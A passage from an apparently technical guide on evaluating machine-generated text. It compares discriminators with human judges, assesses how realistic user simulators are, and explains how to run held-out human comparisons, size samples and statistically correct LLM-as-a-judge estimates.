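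Changing how text is decoded from the same language model could push a discriminator's accuracy below 50%. When tested on top-k text, the discriminator trained on text sampled from the full vocabulary classified almost all the text as human. It gave the texts in that test set an average 7.3% probability of being machine-written, although half of them were. It probably learned to treat unusual words as a sign of machine writing, and top-k text has fewer of them than human text does. The discriminator trained on top-k text probably learned to treat unusual words as a sign of human writing.

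A discriminator trained only on top-k text would rate text sampled from all words as far more humanlike than top-k text, and one trained on text sampled from all words would give the opposite ranking. The discriminator trained on nucleus-sampled text transferred best to the other sampling methods, perhaps because nucleus sampling is a compromise between them.

### How reliable the human judges are

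Disagreement with human judges counts against a discriminator only if the judges can do the task. Ippolito and colleagues first asked crowd workers, whose accuracy was around 50% even on the longest passages. More than 70% of the workers' "definitely" votes were for "human", although half the texts were machine-written. The researchers then recruited students, who went through ten examples as a group before judging passages. The students' accuracy averaged 71.4%, and the best reached 85% or more. Even so, two randomly chosen students gave the same answer for only 59% of passages on average, less than the 61% to 70% agreement between students and discriminators.

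The students and the discriminators were good at different things. The students noticed when a text drifted off topic or said something absurd, such as that Atlanta was the information hub of "the nation's capital". When they mistook human text for machine text, the cause was often broken formatting left over from the web page.

Chatbot replies are even harder to judge because there is so little to read. In *Adversarial Evaluation for Open-Domain Dialogue Generation*, Bruni and Fernández (2017) gave people and a discriminator the same short passages of dialogue, each with one or two lines of context and a reply. They had trained the discriminator to tell real replies from random ones, using about 3.3 million passages from films and telephone calls and no generated text. They tested both judges on random replies and then on replies from a simple chatbot.

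| Source of the dialogue | Random replies: discriminator | Random replies: people | Generated replies: discriminator | Generated replies: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls | 58.3% | 67.0% | 56.7% | 51.7% |
| Film scripts | 67.7% | 67.7% | 63.3% | 46.7% |
| Film subtitles | 73.7% | 64.0% | 70.0% | 51.1% |

People could often recognise a random reply, but with generated replies they were guessing. They labelled 66% to 80% of the generated replies real, about the same share as for real replies. The discriminator did better, though each of its scores for generated replies comes from 60 passages and has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Its score of 70% for film subtitles is clearly above chance, but its 56.7% for telephone calls may not be.

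The experiment also left out the chatbot's repeated replies, which would have been one of the easiest signs for a discriminator to use. Bruni and Fernández found that the discriminator tended to accept a reply if its internal representation of the reply resembled that of the preceding lines. They say it is an open question whether patterns that people can't perceive are useful for building systems that talk to people.

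Accuracy near 50% is as ambiguous for human judges as it is for a discriminator. The chatbot's judges had shown some skill on random replies, which makes it more likely that its individual replies were plausible. The untrained crowd workers who judged GPT-2 had shown no such skill.

### Simulated social media in 2025

The same division reappeared in November 2025 in two studies of simulated social media, one judged by discriminators and the other by people. Pagan and colleagues tested one-sentence replies, and their discriminators stayed 70% to 80% accurate even with the best settings. Some of the simplest methods lowered accuracy most. Ten examples of a user's earlier replies lowered it by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding related posts by the same user lowered it by a further 2 to 10. A written description of the user's persona made almost no difference, and replies from the largest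 model, with 70 billion parameters, were no harder to detect than those from the small ones.

They also checked whether replies that are hard to detect match the real user's reply in meaning. Each model wrote 20 candidate replies to every post. One rule picked the candidate that a classifier was most likely to mistake for human writing, and another picked the candidate closest in meaning to the user's real reply. The table shows the median similarities, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

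| Platform | Persona prompt, no selection | Hardest to detect | Closest in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| X | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

Picking the candidates that were hardest to detect usually lowered a separate discriminator's accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, while picking those closest in meaning had no consistent effect. Pagan and colleagues conclude that sounding human and preserving meaning are competing goals.

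Their numbers support a weaker conclusion, that being hard to detect and being close in meaning seem almost unrelated rather than opposed. The two rules picked the same candidate 5% to 10% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. The hardest-to-detect replies were also about as close in meaning as unselected replies from the same improved prompts (0.17 against 0.16 on X, and 0.19 against 0.20 on Reddit), so the loss of similarity had come mostly from the prompts. It is also unclear how high the similarity should be, because two people replying to the same post would often say different things.

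In *The Collective Turing Test*, 203 participants made 1,205 judgments of Reddit discussions. Each time, they had to pick the real discussion from a pair in which the other was generated from the same post. Both discussions had the same number of comments, the same reply structure, and comments of about the same length. Participants were wrong 39% of the time overall, 44% when Llama 3 70B wrote the generated discussion and 34% when GPT-4o did.

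The paper compares the 39% with a traditional threshold of 30% for passing the Turing test. But someone guessing between two discussions would be wrong 50% of the time, so the participants could tell the difference to some extent, even with Llama, whose discussions they identified 56% of the time.

The length of the discussion had no significant overall effect on accuracy, even though longer discussions make repetition visible. Accuracy was highest with eight comments and fell back towards chance with 16, possibly because people stopped reading carefully. Many of the participants who did best said the generated comments were too formal or polite. About 19% mentioned a lack of personality or too much agreement, and 14% mentioned repetitive language. Another 14% mentioned length, although the researchers had told the models to match the lengths of the real comments.

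People were 61% accurate and discriminators 70% to 80%, even though people had the easier task of choosing between two texts. This gap fits the view of Pagan and colleagues that readers overlook subtle cues. But the studies used different models, and one tested single sentences while the other tested whole discussions. A direct test would have people and a discriminator judge the same texts, as the 2017 and 2019 experiments did.

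### Realistic behaviour and indistinguishable text

Researchers can evaluate user simulators with other measures besides human judges and discriminators. *MIMESIS* uses several automatic measures and warns that these "need not move together". A simulator can match the surface style of real users but reveal information at the wrong time or make the assistant's job too easy.

Its larger, 9-billion-parameter simulator scored 94.0 out of 100 on an index of how closely a simulated user's behaviour matches that of real users, against 80.6 for Claude Opus 5. Several models matched a user's persona easily, including GPT-5.5 (99.3) and MIMESIS (99.4). The models differed in their behaviour over several turns, such as the pacing of the conversation, where MIMESIS scored 91.2 and Claude Opus 5 scored 72.5.

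On a separate set of conversations, a prompted judge could still easily identify the MIMESIS simulator. The judge's accuracy was almost 39 points away from 50%, only 3.6 points closer than for Claude Opus 5. A simulator can therefore score near the maximum on one measure of realism while a judge still tells it from real users nearly nine times out of ten.

In the same paper, the choice of simulator also changed the test result. An assistant based on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of its tasks with real users, but 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading commercial models played the user. A developer who relied on one of those models would think the assistant failed about one task in six, when it fails more than one in three with real users. With two base models that had no special training as simulators, its success rate was about 15 or 16 points lower than with real users. Purpose-built simulators came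 closer, with errors of at most 10.3 points. Neither a fooling rate nor a reader's opinion of the messages would directly show these errors in the success rate.

### Which judge is right?

These results could mean that discriminators detect real defects that people miss. Contexts to Sequences is a poor generator because it keeps writing nearly the same review. The workers missed this only because they read so few of its reviews, and anyone browsing a shop full of them would soon notice. People are also inconsistent judges. In the review study, agreement between workers was 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the people in the dialogue experiment did no better than chance.

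On the opposite reading, discriminators measure things that readers don't care about. Someone who reads one top-k passage isn't affected if common words are slightly too common across a million others. After Pagan and colleagues improved their prompts, the feature that best distinguished the generated replies was average word length, which few readers would mind. A developer who uses the discriminator's ranking to choose a generator can end up with text that has more variety but also more mistakes, as happened with the adversarial review generators.

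Both readings are partly right, because there are two kinds of disagreement. When a discriminator detects generated texts that people take for human writing, the difference is real, unless it is an artefact of how the researchers collected the data. Whether it matters depends on what the text is for. When people detect generated texts that the discriminator misses, the fault is in the discriminator, since the best possible one would use every cue that people use. The review study contained both kinds. The discriminators detected real repetition in the output of Contexts to Sequences, but they missed many ungrammatical reviews that people spotted easily.

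People are the better judges of text that someone will read once, such as a caption, a product description or a suggested email. Ideally, the judges should be similar to the intended readers. Repetition across thousands of outputs does little harm if no reader sees more than one. Gârbacea and colleagues recommend word overlap over discriminators for such tasks. Word overlap may work as a cheap substitute for human judges, but it can't correct for what they miss.

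A discriminator is more useful to a researcher who simulates a population on social media. The results depend on how often people get angry, change the subject or disagree, and a reader can't check those frequencies from one plausible discussion. Synthetic text for training another model is similar, because the model learns from the frequencies as well as from the individual texts. If the aim is to show participants in an experiment a believable discussion, what they notice matters more.

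Chatbots and social media accounts fall in between, since the same person may read hundreds of messages from one of them. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that discriminators are more useful here, and that adversarially trained generators might do better when people judge the whole system instead of single texts. Their experiment couldn't test this, but an evaluator could by giving each person many messages from the same source. If people then start to notice the defect the discriminator detected, it matters to readers.

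## How to run a held-out human comparison

In a held-out human comparison, people judge texts that were not used to train, tune or select the generator or the discriminator. Only readers can show whether people notice or mind a difference that the discriminator has found. Their judgments are an independent check as long as the developers have not used them to improve either model.

### What to hold out

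The prompts should be new, because a generator that has trained on people's answers to a prompt can repeat them and seem more humanlike than it is on other prompts. For a user simulator, the tasks should be new. It also helps to keep all of one person's texts in either the training data or the held-out data, because the generator may otherwise have learned that person's style.

Both the human and the generated texts should also be new. The evaluator fixes the generator's version and settings, generates one text per prompt, and uses all of the texts or a random sample, because discarding the worst outputs would make the results reflect the evaluator's selection as well as the generator's quality.

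The raters' labels must not be used during development. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, counts even informal adjustments as cheating, such as rewording a judge's prompt after reading through its disagreements with the raters. This fits the judge to those particular texts, so its measured error is too low.

The evaluator also has to decide in advance when to look at the results. Suppose raters can't tell the texts apart, and a team tests for a significant difference after every 100 judgments up to 1,000, stopping at the first one it finds. It will report a difference about 19% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A team that hopes for an accuracy near 50% can also stop when the running accuracy happens to be close to that.

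Even a carefully held-out test set becomes less reliable as a team reuses it to choose between versions of a generator. The best-rated version owes part of its lead to luck, as does a checkpoint chosen by a discriminator's score. Among ten equally good versions of a chatbot, each tested on 400 pairs of texts, the top one will look about 4 percentage points better than the average. If the same raters judge every version, the team also selects for whatever those raters believe, so the ratings steer the generator much as a reward would, even though nobody trains on them. For example, if the raters take spelling mistakes as a sign that a person wrote the text, the chosen versions will make more spelling mistakes.

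A team can use two panels of raters. It can consult the development panel as often as it likes, but it uses the final panel only once, with new prompts and new raters. If it changes the generator after seeing the final result, those judgments become development data and the next version needs another final panel. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists questions to settle before the first rating, including how to select the outputs, who the raters will be, what training they will get, and whether the sample is large enough.

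### Choosing the question

Evaluators ask raters several different questions, and the answers are not interchangeable.

| Question | What it measures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person or a machine write this? | Whether readers notice signs of machine writing in one text | Depends on how readily raters answer "human" |
| Which of these two did a person write? | Whether readers can tell the texts apart side by side | Easier than ordinary reading, where there is nothing to compare |
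| Which of these two is better? | Preference | Raters may prefer the text they know is machine-written |
| How typical is this text? | How common readers think such a text is | Needs many raters per text, as with the HUSE ratings |

When raters judge one text at a time, the evaluator should report accuracy on human and machine texts separately, since a rater who calls everything human is right about all the human texts. Pairs largely avoid this problem because exactly one text in each pair is human, but the evaluator has to randomise the order.

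Raters can also answer a different question from the one they were asked. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 native Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o. Participants first chose the passage that was easier to read and then the one they thought a person had written. Half of them received no feedback on their answers during the experiment. In that group, the odds of identifying the human passage correctly were almost eight times as high when participants had found it easier to read. They were largely treating readability as a sign of a human author. An evaluator who wants judgments of both quality and authorship could use a separate group of raters for each, so that one answer doesn't influence the other.

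### Who the raters are

In the early 2020s, evaluators usually hired crowd workers for a few minutes and gave them little or no training. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested this practice with 780 workers, who each labelled five stories, news articles or recipes as human-written or machine-written. The machine-written texts came from GPT-2 or its successor, GPT-3. The workers were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3. In the GPT-3 test, they answered "human" about two thirds of the time. Workers gave spelling, formality and clarity as reasons for both verdicts.

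Another 1,170 workers received one of three short trainings before judging GPT-3's texts. Accuracy was 52% after written advice on what to look for, 55% after three practice texts with explanations, and 53% after three practice pairs. Only the training with practice texts was significantly better than no training, and its improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. The practice texts did change what workers paid attention to, since the share of their comments about content rose from 25% to 50%.

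These results show that the workers could not recognise GPT-3's writing, but other people might have. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found people who could recognise the writing of much newer models. They hired nine freelancers to read news and magazine articles, half of them machine-written. The four who rarely or never used language models for writing flagged 57% of the machine articles and about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, although their average confidence was 4 out of 5. The five who often used them for writing caught 93% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones.

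The five experienced raters then judged four more batches of 60 articles, some of them paraphrased or written with instructions to sound more human. Their majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles in all five batches. They received no training or feedback. Russell and colleagues had selected the first of the five because that person did well on the first batch, but the later batches contained new articles, so lucky selection can't explain the result.

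The majority vote hid large differences among the five raters. One rater caught 87% to 100% of the machine articles in the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet batches, but only 17% of those by the newer o1-pro and none of those that o1-pro had written to sound human. This rater took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both. Experienced raters can therefore go out of date, as trained discriminators do. Another rater had no false alarms in one GPT-4o batch but flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch as machine-written.

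Taking a majority vote also raises accuracy by itself. If five raters are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 99% of the time. If each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right 59% of the time. An evaluator should therefore report individual accuracy as well, since most people read alone.

Experience with a subject doesn't seem to substitute well for experience with machine writing. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a test of 63 university lecturers on academic texts. They recognised 57% of the machine texts and 64% of the human ones, or about 60% overall if the two were equally common.

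Feedback also affects raters' accuracy. In a study by Milička and colleagues, participants who were told the right answer after every pair improved as they went along and were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those without feedback. Participants without feedback were less accurate when they were more confident, so giving confident votes more weight would have made the result worse. Feedback is useful for training raters before a test, but giving it during the test changes how they judge partway through, as may have happened with the human panel in *DIAL*.

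The choice of raters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the question is whether customers will notice anything odd about a chatbot, the raters should resemble the customers. People who work with such text every day are the right raters for testing whether a person could detect anything at all. An evaluator who wants to answer both questions can run both panels and report their results separately.

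### Blinding, tools and agreement

Raters should not know which system wrote a text. Russell and colleagues matched each machine article to a human one with the same title and subtitle, then shuffled the articles and did not tell the raters that they came in pairs. Otherwise, a rater who was sure about one article could have inferred whether a human or a machine wrote the other.

Raters who are familiar with one generator can make a comparison of several unfair. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 which company's model had written each of a set of stories and articles. It named the right company for 98% of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so each company's models evidently have recognisable habits. Raters who use ChatGPT all day may spot its habits and miss Claude's, which would make Claude seem more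 humanlike. The evaluator can ask raters which models they use and report the results for each group.

Raters also have to work without AI tools. In the same study, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English texts. A crowd worker who pastes the texts into a chatbot would do very well, but would no longer be giving a human judgment. Unusually high accuracy from a previously average panel is a reason to check for chatbot use.

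Long sessions make raters less reliable. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, found that people judging news texts improved over the first 15 to 20 and got worse after about 30, when they increasingly called everything fake. Sessions should therefore have fewer than about 30 texts, in random order so that no generator always comes last. Attention checks catch people who don't read at all. Milička and colleagues excluded 33 of 291 participants for failing questions about a passage's topic. The evaluator should set exclusion rules before seeing anyone's accuracy.

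Many evaluators report how far raters agree, often as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was close to 0 when untrained workers judged GPT-3 text, which fits with guessing. But raters can agree and still be wrong if they share a false belief about machine writing. Clark and colleagues found that after the short trainings, higher agreement did not go with higher accuracy. Accuracy is the better measure of a rater when the question is who wrote the text. Questions of quality have no answer key, so agreement is more useful there, though some disagreement will reflect differences in taste.

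### How many judgments are enough

If raters give 100 independent judgments and 55 are correct, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 65%, which includes both guessing (50%) and a clear ability to tell the texts apart.

The number needed depends on the claim. To distinguish a true accuracy of 55% from 50% with 80% power (an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level), the evaluator needs

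n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05)²

or about 780 judgments. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number.

To show that raters *can't* tell the texts apart, the evaluator has to choose a margin that is too small to matter, say 5 points, and show that accuracy lies within it. A result that isn't significantly different from 50% is not enough because, as with a discriminator, it may only mean that the study was small. In the standard equivalence test, the whole 90% interval must fall between 45% and 55%. With about 860 judgments, that interval extends 2.8 points to either side, so the observed accuracy has to be between 47.8% and 52.2%. If the true accuracy is exactly 50%, this happens 80% of the time.

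| Aim | Independent judgments |
|---|---|
| An interval of 10 points either side | about 100 |
| Detect a true accuracy of 55% | about 780 |
| Show accuracy within 5 points of 50%, if it is truly 50% | about 860 |
| Show the same, if it is truly 52% | about 1,700 |

Loth and colleagues collected 2,318 judgments, found no significant difference between the scores for human and machine texts (p = 0.38), and concluded that people can't tell them apart. But about 98% of their texts were machine-written. If the judgments were split the same way, only about 46 were of human texts. With that split, the study would have 80% power only for differences of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, enough to classify about 58% of texts correctly if the scores are bell-shaped. So it could easily have missed a modest ability to tell the texts apart. Loth and colleagues acknowledge that a balanced design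 would have been stronger. Their counts are also inconsistent, since 1,054 participants with at least five judgments each would have given more than 5,000.

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* lists other conclusions of this kind, including one, based on eight reviewers, that reviewers could not distinguish human-written from machine-written personal statements for spine surgery fellowships.

#### Votes that are not independent

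All these sample sizes assume independent judgments, but five votes on one text are not independent. If the text contains an obvious mistake, all five raters are likely to catch it. For k votes per text with a correlation of r between votes on the same text, the effective number of judgments is

effective number = total votes / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Suppose 200 texts receive five votes each, with a correlation of 0.3 between votes on the same text. The 1,000 votes are equivalent to about 455 independent ones. Collecting 20 votes per text quadruples the total but raises the effective number only to about 600. With these 200 texts, the effective number can't exceed 667, however many raters the evaluator adds. It is usually better to collect one or two votes on each of many texts, unless the aim is to measure agreement or typicality.

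Judgments by the same person are also related, since some people are better at the task than others. In the Czech study's no-feedback group, about 127 people made 17 judgments each, roughly 2,160 in all. If these had been independent, the interval around 55.4% would have extended about 2 points on either side. The published interval, 52.0% to 58.7%, is as wide as one from about 850 independent judgments.

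The analysis should therefore account for variation in accuracy between raters and between texts. One way is to fit a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates this variation along with the effects of interest. Another is to repeatedly resample whole raters and whole texts, instead of single votes, and recalculate the result each time.

#### Rankings of a few systems

Evaluators often justify an automatic judge by showing that it ranks systems in the same order as people do. With only four systems, this is weak evidence. Four systems can be ordered in 24 ways, so a random ranking has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the human ranking exactly. It has a 1 in 6 chance of having at most one neighbouring pair the wrong way round, which gives a Kendall's tau of at least 0.67. More human votes would make the human ranking more certain but would not change these odds. The product-review study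 was much more informative because it compared 12 generators. With only four systems, the evaluator can compare the judge's verdict with the human verdict on each text, or report the difference between each pair of systems with its uncertainty interval.

### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

Human judgments are too expensive to collect for tens of thousands of texts. An automatic judge can score them all, but it makes systematic mistakes. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, combines human judgments with automatic scores. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models used as judges, and the same calculation works for a trained discriminator.

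Suppose a judge labels 40% of a generator's 10,000 texts human. The evaluator draws 400 more texts at random from the same generator and gives them to both the judge and a human panel. The judge passes 42% of these and people pass 31%, so the judge is too lenient by 11 points. Subtracting that from its result on the large set gives

corrected estimate = 40% − (42% − 31%) = 29%

The uncertainty depends on how often the judge and the panel disagree about individual texts. Let the 400 texts divide like this:

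| | People say human | People say machine |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says human | 108 | 60 |
| Judge says machine | 16 | 216 |

They disagree on 76 texts, or 19%. The variance given by Chen and colleagues then amounts to

0.40 × 0.60 / 10,000 + (0.19 − 0.11²) / 400

The standard error is the square root of this, about 2.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 25% to 33%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 400 texts, so scoring another 10,000 with the judge would hardly reduce it.

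The table compares this result with other ways of using the same data.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 texts | 40% | ±1 point |
| People alone, 400 texts | 31% | ±4.5 points |
| Simple correction | 29% | ±4.2 points |
| Weighted correction | 30% | ±3.6 points |
| Correction by error rates | 28% | ±6 points |

Using the judge alone gives the narrowest interval but the least accurate estimate. The simple correction is only slightly more precise than the human panel alone, because this judge is mediocre. The weighted version, PPI++, does better because it starts from the human result and adjusts it with the judge's scores only as much as their accuracy justifies.

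The last row uses the earlier equation for estimating how many messages on a forum are machine-written. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this equation for model judges. Here the judge agrees with people on 87% of the texts they call human and 78% of those they call machine-written. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than this method in large samples.

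#### When the correction works

The 400 texts must be a random sample of the output. Suppose the evaluator saved money by showing people only texts that the judge had passed. By the counts above, people would pass 108 of those 168 texts, or 64%, while the judge had passed all of them. Subtracting this 36-point gap from 40% would give an absurd estimate of 4%. Choosing the shortest texts, or those the judge was unsure about, can distort the result in the same way, though less visibly.

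The judge also has to be reasonably good. Arawjo measures this by the squared correlation between the judge's and people's verdicts on the shared texts, ρ². With m human-labelled texts out of N in total, the effective size of the human sample is

effective size = m / (1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N))

In the example, ρ² is about 0.38, so with the weighted correction the 400 human labels give about as much precision as 625 would without it. Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. He also recommends at least 30 human labels for each system, and his software doesn't give a result for fewer than 15.

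The correction is still needed when a judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, uncorrected judges produced the most false findings when their agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because a noisy judge's errors partly hide a small constant bias, whereas a consistent judge makes the bias look like a real difference between systems.

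Each generator needs its own correction, because a judge may be more lenient towards one than another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a shared correction can fail, using judges that marked answers to biology questions as right or wrong. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw scores from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed the judge had the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Prediction-powered corrections made separately for each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overestimated its lead, at 13 to 15 points. Judges of authorship rely on each generator's particular habits, so their error rates probably differ between generators too.

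A new judge prompt also requires a new correction. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the worked examples in a judge's prompt while keeping the answers under evaluation the same. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge's pass rate on one set of questions was 29.5 points away from the human consensus. An equal skew towards rejections had no such effect. Balancing the examples removed the inflation but did not make the judge reliable on individual answers.

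The corrected 29% estimates how often this panel would say "human", and that estimate will be very precise even if the raters are guessing.

### What to report

Shimorina and Belz (2021), in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*, provide a template for recording a human evaluation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks for similar details about human participants, including the resources they had access to. For a comparison of human and generated text, the report should contain:

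- which prompts, texts and raters were new, how often the team had consulted human ratings before the final test, and the rule for stopping
- the source and date of the human texts, the generator's exact version and settings, and any selection, trimming or cleaning of either
- the number of raters, how the evaluator recruited and paid them, their experience with language models, and any training, feedback or tools they had
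- the exact question, the share of machine texts, and whether raters knew that share
- the rules for excluding raters and how many people they excluded
- accuracy on human and machine texts separately, for individuals as well as majority votes, with intervals that allow for repeated raters and texts
- for any claim that people can't tell the difference, the margin and the date when the team chose it
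- for a corrected judge, its version and prompt, how the evaluator sampled the shared texts, and both the raw and the corrected rates for each generator

*Evaluating NLG systems* (2023) also recommends breaking results down by type of input and archiving the individual ratings, the instructions and all the outputs. Others can then use the individual ratings to recalculate an interval that wrongly treated every vote as independent.

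### When sounding human is not the goal

Clark and colleagues recommend a shift from asking whether text seems human to testing whether it is useful. Text with a fooling rate of 50% can still serve its purpose poorly. For a chatbot that gives advice, raters can judge whether the advice would help. For a tool that drafts emails, the evaluator can measure how much people edit the drafts before sending them. A hospital that wants synthetic notes for training a diagnostic model can train one version on them and another on real notes, then test both on real notes that neither was trained on.

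An evaluator of a user simulator can compare whole collections of conversations, since readers who judge conversations one at a time miss differences between populations. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared about 1,000 real chatbot conversations with simulators' attempts at the same tasks. The comparison covered eight dimensions, including what users wanted, what feedback they gave, what they revealed about themselves and how many errors they made. For several of these, the paper reports the total variation distance between the real and simulated frequencies.

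Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told to act as a human user and 2,102 when given a detailed persona. With the simpler instruction, its rate of language errors was close to real users' (9.9 against 9.2), so checking only for errors would have made it look realistic. Simulated users also tended to give more positive feedback and volunteer more background information, which makes an assistant's job easier.

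The most direct check is whether an assistant gets the same results with simulated users as with real ones. For example, the success rates should match, or the same chatbots should fail with both, as in *DIAL*. If developers adjust the simulator until its success rate matches that of a known set of real conversations, they then have to test it on a held-out assistant and held-out tasks.
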